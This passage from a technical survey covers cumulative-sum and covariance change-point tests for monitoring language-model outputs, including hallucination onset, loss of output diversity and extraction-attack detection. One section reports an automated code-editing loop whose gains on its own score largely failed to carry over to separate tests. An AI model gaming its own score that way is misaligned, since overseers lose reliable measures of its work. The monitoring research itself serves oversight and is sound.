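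The arithmetic suggests that it could have. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses moves by $s$ standard deviations in one direction and the rest stay as they were. Along that direction,

$$\text{mean} = \varepsilon s, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2.$$

The second term in the variance comes from the gap between the two groups. If 5% of traffic moves six standard deviations, the mean moves by only 0.3, but the variance rises from 1 to 2.71. At an ARL of 1,000, the shift in the mean provides 0.045 nats per observation, for a bound of about 150 observations, while the rise in variance provides 0.36 nats, for a bound of about 20. A test could hardly do better than 20, because only one response in 20 is altered. When the altered fraction is small, the variance provides more evidence than the mean if the altered responses move by more than about one and a half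 standard deviations.

Someone who knew the direction of the change could skip the CUSUM and flag each response that lay six standard deviations out along it, but the direction is usually unknown. With 100 coordinates, an altered response has an average squared length of 136, against 100 for a normal one, and a chart of squared length that limits false alarms to one per 1,000 responses would flag fewer than a quarter of the altered ones. The total variance doesn't help much either, because it rises only from 100 to 101.7. To use the 0.36 nats, a test has to find the one direction in which the variance has grown.

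If a fault spreads to all traffic, the variance rises until half the responses are altered and then falls back to 1, while the mean keeps shifting until it has moved the full six standard deviations. Monitoring only the mean would therefore be slow to detect the fault at the start, but a monitor that tracks only the variance would miss it if monitoring began after the fault had reached all traffic.

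*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) measured how hard small fractions are to detect. It mixed ordinary queries to a language model with queries from an attacker trying to copy the model, then compared the whole distribution of each window with a benign reference sample. The detector flagged every window that held only attack queries, but only 59.7% of windows in which 5% of the queries came from the attacker. When 1% of the reference sample also came from the attacker, the detection rate for the 5% windows fell to 31.0%. The loss is similar in the six-standard-deviation example, where 1% contamination raises the reference variance from 1 to 1.36 and cuts the evidence in the variance from 0.36 nats to 0.15.

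The example also assumes that the altered responses vary as much as the normal ones. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), a review of methods for finding a few weak signals among many measurements, reports that the variance within the altered group can abruptly change whether any test will detect that group.

### Widening, narrowing and rotation

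Changes in spread can take very different forms. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of safety classifiers that use a model's embeddings as input, simulates three kinds of drift: random noise in every direction, a push along one fixed direction, and a rotation of the whole space. The noise widens the distribution, the push shifts its mean, and the rotation can leave both the mean and the total variance unchanged.

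Xie, Xie and Moustakides (2018), in *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection*, work with the simplest model of a rotation. Every direction has variance 1 except one, $u_1$, which has variance $1 + \rho$, and at the change point the extra variance moves to another direction, $u_2$. If the angle between the two is $\theta$, the general formula for normal data gives

$$D = \frac{\rho^2 \sin^2\theta}{2(1+\rho)}.$$

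The table compares such a rotation with the other changes in spread, for 100 coordinates and an ARL of 1,000.

| Change | Total variance | Evidence in the spread (nats per observation) | Lorden's bound (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variance rises by 10% | 100 → 110 | 0.23 | 30 |
| Every variance falls by 10% | 100 → 90 | 0.27 | 26 |
| 5% of responses move six standard deviations in one direction | 100 → 101.7 | 0.36 | 20 |
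| A direction with variance 4 turns by 30° | 103 → 103 | 0.28 | 25 |

All four changes are about equally detectable by a test designed for the specific change. A test of total variance would detect the first two, be very slow to detect the third and have no power against the fourth. The bounds also assume that the new covariance is known, but it would normally have to be estimated. For a rotation, Xie, Xie and Moustakides suggest removing the old direction from the data and looking for extra variance in what remains. This is simpler but, as they acknowledge, it loses information. In the 30° example, it leaves less than 0.10 nats of the original 0.28.

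Detecting a narrowing requires a separate CUSUM. When $r$ is below 1, the coefficient of $x^2$ in the log-likelihood ratio is negative, so observations close to the mean count as evidence of a change. A CUSUM designed for widening counts the same observations as evidence against a change, and drifts down faster than it did before the narrowing. A narrowing can also hide a shift in the mean, as *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) points out for charts of averages. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation while the standard deviation halves. The chance that an observation exceeds an upper limit of three old standard deviations falls from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 31,000. A CUSUM for the mean avoids this problem because its drift depends only on the mean.

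Many embedding models rescale every vector to length 1, so the squared length of the mean vector plus the total variance always equals 1. The total variance cannot rise unless the mean vector gets shorter, so a mean test has some chance of detecting a uniform widening. However, the covariance can still rotate, or variance can shift from one direction to another, without changing the mean. To separate changes in mean from changes in spread, an operator can record the vectors before rescaling.

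Sequential tests for changes in a large covariance matrix are recent. Bao, Cheong and colleagues (2026) note in *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* that most research so far has searched historical data for such changes.

### Hallucination onset: evidence in the spread

Normal data with known parameters show what a variance test could gain. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures how much of the evidence for a change lies in the mean and how much in the spread in real language-model output. The change point is the first token of a hallucination, a stretch of text that the source material does not support. The data come from RAGTruth, a corpus of model responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinated stretches. Its test portion contains 2,700 responses, 943 of them with at least one hallucination. Each token has 33 measurements,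 including text statistics, scores for whether the source supports it, and the log-probabilities from the model that wrote it.

Itkin estimated from the training portion that the 33 measurements provide 3.5 nats per hallucinated token. At an ARL of 100 tokens, Lorden's lower bound on detection delay is then 1.3 tokens. The detectors, with thresholds matched at that ARL, had much longer delays.

| Detector | Average delay for onsets caught (tokens) | Onsets caught |
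|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

An ARL of 100 tokens is lenient. Responses average about 120 tokens, so a detector at this setting raises roughly one false alarm per clean response, and it still misses most hallucinations. The delays in the table exclude those misses. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens remaining in the response, the average delay rose to 56–66 tokens.

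Most of the improvement from 30.8 tokens to 11.5 came from a better score for each token. Replacing logistic regression with boosted trees cut 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the trees' scores in a CUSUM cut another 4.5. Still, the network's score provided only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats. Neither recalibrating it nor adding a measure of whether the model contradicts itself when it answers again helped much.

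Itkin's explanation is that a CUSUM of this kind uses only the shift in the mean of its score, and in these data most of the change is elsewhere. The difference in means between faithful and hallucinated tokens accounts for 0.40 nats of the 3.5. A test confined to the mean of the raw measurements would face a bound of about 12 tokens instead of 1.3. Itkin then ran a CUSUM on the part of the normal log-likelihood ratio that depends on covariance,

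$$\tfrac12\, x^\top\left(\Sigma_0^{-1} - \Sigma_1^{-1}\right)x,$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances for faithful and hallucinated tokens. It caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 10 points and a similar delay. The part that depends on the mean did worse than the trees. Itkin calls the gain modest, and it appeared only for responses from models with open weights.

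The experiment is good evidence that the spread changes at onset, but much weaker evidence that a monitor can easily use that change. A CUSUM that treated the 33 measurements as independent and normal could use changes in both mean and variance, yet it took about 41 tokens to detect an onset, longer than logistic regression, because the assumed densities fitted the data badly. A CUSUM on the best fixed linear combination of the raw measurements, which responds only to a shift in the mean, caught 34% of onsets, fewer than the boosted trees but more than either version of the recurrent network in the table.

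The figure of 3.5 nats is also an estimate under the same independent-normal model. A nearest-neighbour method that does not assume normality gave 2.8 nats, which would raise the share due to the means from 11% to 14%. Some of the 33 measurements are running totals or averages over several tokens, so successive tokens provide overlapping evidence and the bound of 1.3 tokens is probably too low. All the figures come from one corpus.

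### When narrowing is the harm

A model can go wrong by becoming too uniform, although operators tend to associate faults with erratic output. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 family of open models through the training stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and computed the average cosine distance between the responses' embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, this average estimates their total variance for a given prompt. The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model and 0.11 in the finished model that answers directly.

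On creative-writing prompts, the reasoning model told more similar stories in more varied words. The distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so measuring lexical diversity alone would have missed the loss of variety in the stories.

Some narrowing is welcome, because wrong answers are one source of variety. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from other losses of diversity by measuring diversity again among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of that narrowing came from removing errors. The remaining loss can reduce the benefit of majority voting. On school mathematics problems, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the reasoning model's by only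 0.4, because the reasoning model's answers were nearly identical. On questions built around common misconceptions, though, voting made every model worse.

These comparisons hold the prompts fixed. In live traffic, differences between prompts add to the variance, so the same change within prompts is a smaller fraction of the total. If those differences added 0.5, a fall from 0.32 to 0.12 within prompts would lower the total variance from 0.82 to 0.62, a drop of 24% instead of 62%. Sending the same prompts several times at each check separates the two sources of variance.

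A monitor also cannot assume that a new model's outputs will be too uniform rather than too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide, which they call a collision. On survey questions, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents. On programming problems, where the researchers used a graded measure of similarity, the models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level. They also prove that the difference in collision probability between two distributions is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If the collision probability on a fixed prompt changes by 0.2, each response therefore provides an average of at least 0.04 nats of evidence that the distribution has changed.

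The choice of measure mattered most in an experiment with automated research. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, had a language model repeatedly edit the code that trains a smaller model, keeping each edit that improved a score. They tracked the 20 most recently accepted edits in two ways. Surface diversity was the average difference between the edits as text. The other measure sorted edits into categories by what they were trying to do, such as adjusting the learning rate, and computed the entropy of the category shares $p_c$:

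$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

On a task that trained a small model to follow instructions, surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, so a change-point test on it would have had no shift to detect. But the entropy of the kinds of edit fell from 1.76 nats at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, equivalent to going from about six equally common kinds to about three.

Over the same period, the gap widened between the loop's gains on its own score and its gains on separate tests. By iteration 300, less than half of the apparent gain carried over to the separate tests. He and colleagues found the same pattern with a second code-editing system, which had higher surface diversity (0.74) and a final entropy of 1.22. Raising the temperature of the model that proposed the edits had little effect on the entropy or the gap.

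The narrowing may explain only part of that gap. Across all four tasks, undoing edits whenever scores on the separate tests lagged too far behind increased the carried-over share of the gain from 44% to 67%, but the number of distinct kinds of edit still fell by 55%, compared with 68% without this step. A fall in entropy is therefore a reason to run the separate tests, but its size doesn't show how large the harm is.

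## Cumulative-sum tests for mean and variance in many dimensions

A CUSUM can use the evidence in the mean and in the variance together if its increment contains both. For one coordinate, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change, the log-likelihood ratio for a change to mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\ell_t = \tfrac12 x_t^2 - \frac{(x_t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \tfrac12\ln\sigma^2.$$

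Suppose a CUSUM is designed to detect a rise in the mean from 0 to 1 together with a fall in the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. An observation of 1 adds 1.19 to the running total, but an observation of 3 subtracts 2.8 because it lies four of the new standard deviations from the new mean. A CUSUM for the mean alone would add 2.5 for an observation of 3.

### Estimating the change as it happens

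Computing the increment requires values for $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, which the operator rarely knows. The chart in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* estimates them from the observations since the running total was last zero. It excludes the current observation from the estimates, so that observation's likelihood ratio still has an expected value of 1 before a change, as the usual bound on false alarms requires.

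Estimates from two or three observations are erratic, so the chart blends them with a prior guess. If $N_t$ observations with sum $S_t$ have arrived since the last zero, the estimate of a raised mean is

$$\hat\mu_t = \max\left(0.25,\; \frac{1 + S_t}{4 + N_t}\right),$$

as if four earlier observations had averaged 0.25. The variance estimate works similarly. Its stated starting values are about 1.15 for a rise and 1/1.15 for a fall, but the printed formula and constants give 1.36 and 0.95, so anyone coding the chart should choose the starting values deliberately and recompute the threshold.

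The mean and the variance can each rise, fall or stay the same, which gives eight kinds of change once the case where neither changes is excluded. The chart keeps a running total for each kind. Totals for a rise and a fall in variance have different distributions on unchanged data, so they can't be compared directly. The chart therefore converts each non-zero total $C$ to $q = -\ln(1 - F(C))$, where $F(C)$ is the share of non-zero totals below $C$ in simulations without a change. Only about one in 1,100 of those simulated totals exceeds a total with a $q$ of 7. The chart raises an alarm when the largest of the eight $q$ values passes a threshold, and the total responsible indicates the kind of change. A high ARL puts the threshold far out in the tail of $F$, and estimating that tail takes a very large simulation.

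The table gives average detection delays at an ARL of 500, from 10,000 simulated streams per case. The other methods are Yanhong Wu's 2017 adaptive CUSUM, which has no cumulative sum for decreases in variance; a generalised likelihood ratio over the last 800 observations; and a likelihood ratio based on exponentially weighted averages, for which the table gives the range of delays across four weightings.

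| Change | Adaptive chart | Wu's chart | Generalised likelihood ratio | Weighted averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean +0.25 | 101 | 131 | 101 | 85–162 |
| Mean +0.5 | 32 | 36 | 34 | 33–45 |
| Standard deviation × 1.2 | 83 | 121 | 78 | 76–137 |
| Standard deviation × 2 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 9–11 |
| Standard deviation × 0.8 | 92 | – | 104 | 77–203 |
| Standard deviation × 0.5 | 31 | – | 41 | 19–33 |
| Mean +0.25 and standard deviation × 0.5 | 29 | 328 | 37 | 18–32 |

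The adaptive chart is rarely the fastest, but it is never far behind and doesn't require choosing a weighting. The last row gives the strongest reason to monitor for both increases and decreases in variance. When the standard deviation halves along with a small rise in the mean, Wu's chart takes two and a half times as long to detect the change as when only the mean rises. The adaptive chart detects the combined change more than three times as fast as the rise alone. All these results are for independent normal data with a known starting mean and variance.

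### The sum or the maximum

An operator could run one such chart on each of 384 embedding coordinates and stop at the first alarm. To keep the overall ARL at 10,000, each chart would need an ARL of about 3.8 million if the coordinates were independent. This raises the evidence needed for an alarm by $\ln 384 \approx 6$ nats, from 9.2 to about 15.2, so a change in one coordinate takes about two-thirds longer to detect.

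This penalty for taking a maximum over coordinates is modest, but a maximum also ignores agreement between coordinates. If all 384 shift slightly in the same period, the evidence in any single chart may be too weak to stop it, even though the total evidence is overwhelming. Summing the evidence across coordinates uses that agreement but also adds noise from every coordinate that hasn't changed.

A calculation with 100 independent coordinates shows the size of the trade-off. Let $z_j$ be the sum of $n$ observations of coordinate $j$, divided by $\sqrt n$. One test uses $\sum_j z_j^2$ and the other uses $\max_j |z_j|$, each with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000. In both rows, the mean vector shifts by a distance of one standard deviation.

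| Shift | Observations for an even chance of detection: sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate moves by 1 | 50 | 20 |
| All 100 coordinates move by 0.1 | 50 | 380 |

These are single tests at a fixed time, but sequential versions show the same pattern. A change is *sparse* if it affects few coordinates and *dense* if it affects many. The sum is the safer choice when the operator doesn't know which to expect, since in its worst case here it is only two and a half times slower than the maximum.

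Li (2021), in *Max-Type and Sum-Type Procedures for Online Change-Point Detection in the Mean*, uses the same two words for something else. Both of Li's rules sum over coordinates, and the maximum or sum runs over the possible change points within a window. For a window of $H$ observations split after the $t$-th, the statistic is

$$U_t = \frac{t(H-t)}{H}\left(\overline{x_i^\top x_j}^{\,\text{before}} + \overline{x_i^\top x_j}^{\,\text{after}} - 2\,\overline{x_i^\top x_j}^{\,\text{across}}\right),$$

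where each bar is an average over pairs of different observations: both before the split, both after it, or one from each side. At the true change point, the expected value of the bracket is $\Delta^2$, the squared distance between the old and new mean vectors. Leaving out products of an observation with itself removes a term that reflects only the total variance. The standard deviation of $U_t$ without a change is about $\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$, so the reference sample has to supply one number, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, and nobody has to invert a covariance matrix.

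The max-type rule stops when the largest standardised $U_t$ in the window exceeds a threshold $a$, like a CUSUM. The sum-type rule adds up all the $U_t$ first, like the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical alternative to the CUSUM that adds the likelihood ratios of all possible change points. Li derives the ARL of each from its threshold. For the max-type rule,

$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,H\,e^{a^2/2}}{a^3\, I(a,H)},$$

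where $I$ is an integral over the position of the split that a computer evaluates numerically. An operator can solve this for $a$ instead of simulating.

The formula becomes more accurate as the number of coordinates grows. With 2,500 coordinates and a nominal ARL of 7,000, the simulated ARLs were 6,867 for the max-type rule and 7,254 for the sum-type rule. With 1,000 coordinates they were 4,781 and 6,152, so the max-type rule raised false alarms almost 1.5 times as often as intended. Simulation would be safer than the formula for a 384-coordinate embedding, which is smaller still. The max-type rule had shorter delays than the sum-type rule, especially for small changes.

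The leading term of the delay is $a\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}/\Delta^2$. For 384 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the threshold of 4.6 that Li uses for an ARL of 7,000, and a shift of total length 1, this is about 127 observations, so a window of 100 would be too short. Once post-change observations fill the window, both sides of every split look alike and the statistic falls back towards zero, so the rule will probably miss any change it hasn't detected by then.

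### Searching over sizes and numbers of coordinates

Chen, Wang and Samworth, in *High-Dimensional Multiscale Online Changepoint Detection*, the manual for their R package ocd, offer a method that combines the maximum and the sum. In every coordinate it runs a set of CUSUMs, each designed for a shift of a different size and direction. Each CUSUM also records its *tail length*, the number of observations since it was last zero, which is a running guess at how long ago a change occurred. The method then computes three statistics:

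- The *diagonal* statistic is the largest of all the single-coordinate CUSUMs.
- The *dense* statistic takes the tail length $\tau$ of one CUSUM, sums every other coordinate over the last $\tau$ observations, squares those sums, divides by $\tau$ and adds them up. It repeats this for every CUSUM and keeps the largest result.
- The *sparse* statistic does the same but counts only coordinates whose sums exceed a cut-off.

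An alarm follows when any statistic passes its own threshold. The manual's example for 100 coordinates uses thresholds of 11.6, 179.5 and 54.9.

The method takes the tail length from one coordinate instead of searching over all past times, so memory and computation per observation don't grow with the length of the stream. Both grow slightly faster than the square of the number of coordinates. For 384 coordinates, the method stores a few million numbers.

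*High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (2020), which introduced the method, compares it with three others in simulations. Yajun Mei's method uses the maximum and the sum of single-coordinate CUSUMs. Yao Xie and David Siegmund's method and Hock Peng Chan's method both search a window and assume that a certain fraction of coordinates has changed. The table shows delays for 2,000 coordinates and a shift with a total length of 1.

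| Coordinates that change | ocd | Mei | Xie–Siegmund | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 317 | 80 | 60 |
| 44 | 136 | 596 | 149 | 145 |
| 2,000 | 361 | 2,127 | 1,020 | 2,075 |

Chan's method is slightly faster for the sparse change, but ocd is much faster for the dense one. The gap widens for smaller shifts. When 5 of 100 coordinates change and the shift's total length is 0.25, ocd takes 584 observations and the Xie–Siegmund method takes 2,147. The Xie–Siegmund method is probably slower because the package's default window of 200 observations is too short to accumulate evidence for so small a shift.

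*High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* also proves that the method's ARL is at least the nominal value for normal data. However, the method assumes that the coordinates are uncorrelated, as Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *gridcp*, and this matters for embeddings. The package rescales each coordinate by its own mean and standard deviation, which does not remove correlation. If groups of coordinates rise and fall together, the dense statistic fluctuates more than the theory allows and false alarms become more frequent.

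### Streams that depend on their own past

Successive observations from one conversation resemble each other, which affects the variance of any average. If each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, fading geometrically, the variance of a long average is three times what it would be for independent data. Gösmann, Stoehr and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series*, build this into the statistic. After a reference sample of $m$ observations and $k$ monitored ones, the statistic for coordinate $h$ is

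$$E_h(k) = \max_{0\le j<k}\; \frac{k-j}{\sqrt m\,\hat\sigma_h}\left|\bar x_h^{\,\text{latest } k-j} - \bar x_h^{\,\text{first } m+j}\right|.$$

Here $\hat\sigma_h^2$ estimates the *long-run variance*, the ordinary variance plus the covariances between observations at all time lags. For each possible change point, the statistic compares the average since that point with the average of all earlier observations, including the reference sample. The monitor divides $E_h(k)$ by $1 + k/m$, takes the maximum over coordinates, and raises an alarm if that maximum exceeds a threshold.

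This threshold limits the probability of any false alarm during a fixed-length monitoring period, instead of setting an ARL. Gösmann and colleagues prove that the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extremes, as the reference sample and the number of coordinates grow. Convergence is slow, so they recommend estimating the threshold with a bootstrap, which simulates data resembling the reference sample.

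Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues (2026), in *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series*, remove the fixed end date and shorten the delays. Their statistic compares the reference average with the average of every recent block, and it multiplies the difference in sums for a block of $b$ observations by

$$\frac{\sqrt m}{b^{\beta}\,(m+k)^{1-\beta}}, \qquad 0 \le \beta < \tfrac12.$$

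A larger $\beta$ gives short blocks more weight. With 2,000 observations, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.4 multiplies the contribution of the latest 20 by 6.3 and that of the latest 1,000 by only 1.3. Abrupt changes then trigger an alarm sooner, but the theory holds for fewer coordinates at a given reference sample size, although the permitted number still grows faster than any power of that size.

The method also lists the coordinates that have crossed the threshold and can keep monitoring the rest, which is useful when a fault spreads. Its published bootstrap draws independent normal vectors using the reference sample's ordinary covariance matrix, which reproduces the dependence between coordinates but not the dependence over time. For a strongly autocorrelated stream, the threshold will therefore be too low unless the operator uses the long-run covariance instead.

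Both methods examine every past time at each new observation, so they need more computation as the stream grows. Moen and colleagues' Python package, gridcp, avoids this for a wide class of tests by keeping running sums at only a small set of past times, closely spaced near the present and increasingly far apart further back. If a change occurred $g$ observations ago, in the more recent half of the stream, the set always contains a time between $g/2$ and $g$ observations ago. The test can therefore compare a block that contains only post-change data, and at least half of it, with everything earlier. Memory and computation grow only with the logarithm of the stream's length. The package includes tests for means, variances and covariances and sets their thresholds by simulation.

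### Three routes to the spread

All the many-coordinate tests so far, apart from some in gridcp, look for a change in the mean. The cheapest way to use them on the variance is to change the data. Standardise each coordinate with the reference mean and standard deviation, then give the mean detector

$$y_j = \frac{x_j^2 - 1}{\sqrt2}.$$

For normal data, $y_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1 before the change. If the variance of coordinate $j$ changes to $r$, the mean of $y_j$ becomes $(r-1)/\sqrt2$. If 100 variances rise by 10%, the mean of each $y_j$ shifts by 0.07, and the combined shift has Euclidean length 0.71. Judging from ocd's delays for dense shifts in 100 coordinates, a shift of that length would take about 150 observations to detect. For a test designed for exactly this change, Lorden's bound is about 36 observations at ocd's default ARL of 5,000. A delay about four times as long is reasonable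 for a test that can be used without knowing which variances will change, or by how much.

Squares are far from normally distributed. A single $y_j$ exceeds 4.4 about once in 140 observations, whereas a normal variable does so once in 185,000. Thresholds computed for normal data will produce many false alarms, so the operator has to recompute them on squared data. The squares also respond to changes in the mean, because a shift of $\delta$ raises the average of $x_j^2$ by $\delta^2$. If two coordinates become correlated while their variances stay the same, the average of every $y_j$ also stays the same. Squaring the data along the main directions of the reference covariance, instead of along the original coordinates, would detect some rotations, such as a dominant direction turning away from its old position.

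Li and Li (2023), in *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks*, monitor the whole covariance matrix without ever computing it. Their starting point is that for two independent observations with mean zero, the expected value of $(x_i^\top x_j)^2$ is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i\Sigma_j)$. For each split of a window, they average these squared products before, after and across the split, and combine them as in $U_t$ above. At the true change point, the expected result is

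$$\operatorname{tr}\{(\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1)^2\},$$

the sum of squared differences between all entries of the two covariance matrices. The rule adds up the results for all splits, giving more weight to those near the middle.

To allow for dependence over time, Li and Li assume that observations more than $M$ steps apart are independent, and leave out all closer pairs. They estimate $M$ from the reference sample of 200 observations. With 384 coordinates and a window of 100, the monitor stores 38,400 numbers plus a table of products, and each new observation requires 100 inner products. This is less storage and computation than ocd needs, even though the test covers all 73,536 covariances.

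In simulations with 1,000 coordinates, a window of 100 and a nominal ARL of about 5,000, Li and Li raised the correlation between neighbouring coordinates from 0 to 0.6. The average delay was 16 observations for independent data and 24 when $M$ was 2. A shift to 0.6 is large. By their bound, the rule can detect correlations of this kind only down to about 0.065, because a weaker change fills the window before the statistic reaches the threshold. The simulated ARLs ranged from 4,253 to 6,570 across settings with a window of 100.

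Because the test sums over all entries, it is weak against a change in only a few covariances. Li and Li recommend methods based on the largest entry for that case. Their theory also excludes reference data with very strong correlations, such as an equal correlation between every pair of coordinates. Li and Li warn that the rule cannot detect a change in the mean. More precisely, the rule centres the data on the reference mean, so a shift $\delta$ adds $\delta\delta^\top$ to the covariance. A small shift has almost no effect, and a large one looks like new variance in one direction.

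The classical approach is to test the mean vector and covariance matrix together. Zamba, in *A Multivariate Change point Model for Change in Mean Vector*, applies the normal likelihood ratio to every possible split of the data so far. With $n$ observations split after the $k$-th, the statistic is

$$(n-1)\ln|S_{1:n}| - (k-1)\ln|S_{1:k}| - (n-k-1)\ln|S_{k+1:n}|,$$

where $|S|$ is the determinant of the sample covariance matrix of each stretch. A shift in the mean or a change in the covariance makes the pooled determinant larger than the separate ones would suggest. Zamba divides the statistic by its expected value without a change, which makes splits near the ends comparable with those in the middle.

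This chart needs no reference sample, and rotating, rescaling or mixing the coordinates does not change its result. But with $p$ coordinates, the segments before and after a candidate split each need at least $p+1$ observations, because otherwise a determinant is zero. With 384 coordinates, testing cannot start before observation 770, and the chart cannot place a split at the true change point until 385 observations after it. Recomputing every determinant at each step also takes a lot of computation. Zamba's thresholds, based on 5 million simulations, cover at most 20 coordinates and 150 observations. Even with two coordinates, the chart took about 430 observations to detect a 20% fall in both variances at an ARL of 500, barely sooner than a false alarm. The chart suits a short vector, such as one score for each of a few tendencies, but not an embedding.

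Combining a dense mean test and a dense covariance test would avoid the determinants. *Simultaneous Detection and Localization of Mean and Covariance Changes in High Dimensions* (2025) does this for finished datasets, using two statistics that become independent as the data grow. It lists a sequential version as future work. Until one exists, an operator can run two monitors together, each with about twice the desired ARL.

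### When the window is not much longer than the vector

The remaining option is the plug-in CUSUM of Malinas and colleagues, in which estimation error cancels part of the evidence. Their analysis measures that loss by letting $p$ and the window length $n$ grow together, with $p/n$ approaching a constant $\gamma$. If $D_\infty$ is the evidence and $\mathcal D_\infty$ the loss, both expressed as divergences divided by $p$, the worst-case delay is approximately

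$$\frac{\ln(\mathrm{ARL})}{p\,(D_\infty - \mathcal D_\infty)}.$$

In the classical theory $\gamma$ is zero and so is the loss $\mathcal D_\infty$. For the ordinary sample covariance with $0<\gamma<1$, standard results on large random matrices give

$$\mathcal D_\infty = \tfrac12\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - 2 - \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ln(1-\gamma)\right].$$

The table applies this to 384 coordinates. Each coordinate provides 0.153 nats per observation if every variance doubles, and 0.0023 nats if every variance rises by 10%.

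| Window | Loss per coordinate | Left if variances double | Left if variances rise by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (2 × coordinates) | 0.347 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| 3,840 (10 ×) | 0.030 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 38,400 (100 ×) | 0.0025 | 0.15 | −0.0002 |

A negative number means the CUSUM keeps drifting down after the change. Even a window 100 times as long as the vector is slightly too short to detect a 10% rise in every variance. Li and Li's approach or a test on the squared coordinates could detect that rise without estimating a full covariance matrix.

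Malinas and colleagues recommend *shrinkage*, which keeps the directions of the sample covariance but adjusts the variance along each one. They prove that a version by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf minimises the loss among estimators of this type, and it works even when $p$ exceeds $n$. In the table's examples all variances are equal, so the right adjustment makes them equal again and the loss tends to zero. Shrinkage helps less when the change creates a few new dominant directions, because it keeps the errors in the sample's directions.

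These formulas help determine whether a plug-in monitor can work, but they do not forecast its delay, because the proof requires $\ln(\mathrm{ARL})$ to be much larger than $n^2$. For a window of 768, $n^2$ is about 590,000, whereas an ARL of 10,000 gives $\ln(\mathrm{ARL}) \approx 9.2$. Malinas and colleagues report no simulations. Dividing by $p$ also restricts the theory to dense changes, because evidence from a single direction, divided by $p$, tends to zero as $p$ grows.

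Their analysis also takes the distribution before the change as known, so it does not cover errors from a small reference sample. Those errors matter even for tests that never estimate a covariance. The mean of $m$ independent reference observations differs from the true mean vector by about $\sqrt{p/m}$ standard deviations. With 384 coordinates and 1,000 observations, that is 0.62, which has the same effect as a permanent shift of that length on a monitor that treats the estimate as exact. Judging from ocd's simulated delays, the monitor would raise a false alarm within several hundred observations, whatever its nominal ARL. With 10,000 reference observations, the distance is still 0.2. Li's window statistics avoid the problem because they compare recent observations with each other.

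The table compares the methods for $p$ coordinates, a window of $H$ observations and $k$ observations so far. It gives computing requirements as orders of magnitude for a straightforward implementation.

| Method | Change detected | Dense or sparse | Dependence allowed | Memory | Computation per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive mean-variance CUSUM | Mean, variance or both | One coordinate | None | Constant | Constant |
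| Li's max-type and sum-type rules | Mean | Dense | Between coordinates | $Hp + H^2$ | $Hp + H^2$ |
| ocd | Mean | Both | None | $p^2\log p$ | $p^2\log p$ |
| Gösmann and colleagues' maximum | Mean | Sparse | Between coordinates and over time | $kp$ | $kp$ |
| Bastian and colleagues' multiscale maximum | Mean | Sparse | Between coordinates; over time if the threshold allows for it | $kp$ | $kp$ |
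| Mean detector on squared coordinates | Variance of each coordinate, large mean shifts | As for the detector | As for the detector | As for the detector | As for the detector |
| Li and Li's covariance rule | Covariance | Dense | Between coordinates; over time up to lag $M$ | $Hp + H^2$ | $Hp + H^2$ |
| Zamba's likelihood ratio | Mean, covariance or both | Any, for up to about 20 coordinates | Between coordinates | $kp$ | $kp^3$ |
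| Plug-in CUSUM with shrinkage | Mean, covariance or both | Dense | Between coordinates | $Hp + p^2$ | $Hp^2 + p^3$ |

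## Statistics whose thresholds need no fitted parameters

A slightly wrong reference mean or covariance can set off false alarms even when the threshold is right. One way to avoid this is to use a *pivotal statistic*, whose distribution when nothing has changed does not depend on the data's unknown parameters. The textbook example is Student's t. If two batches of $n$ measurements come from the same normal distribution, the gap between their averages scales with the unknown standard deviation $\sigma$, so setting a threshold for the gap requires an estimate of $\sigma$. Dividing the gap by a standard deviation computed from the same two batches cancels $\sigma$. The ratio's distribution depends only on $n$, so the threshold is known before any data arrive.

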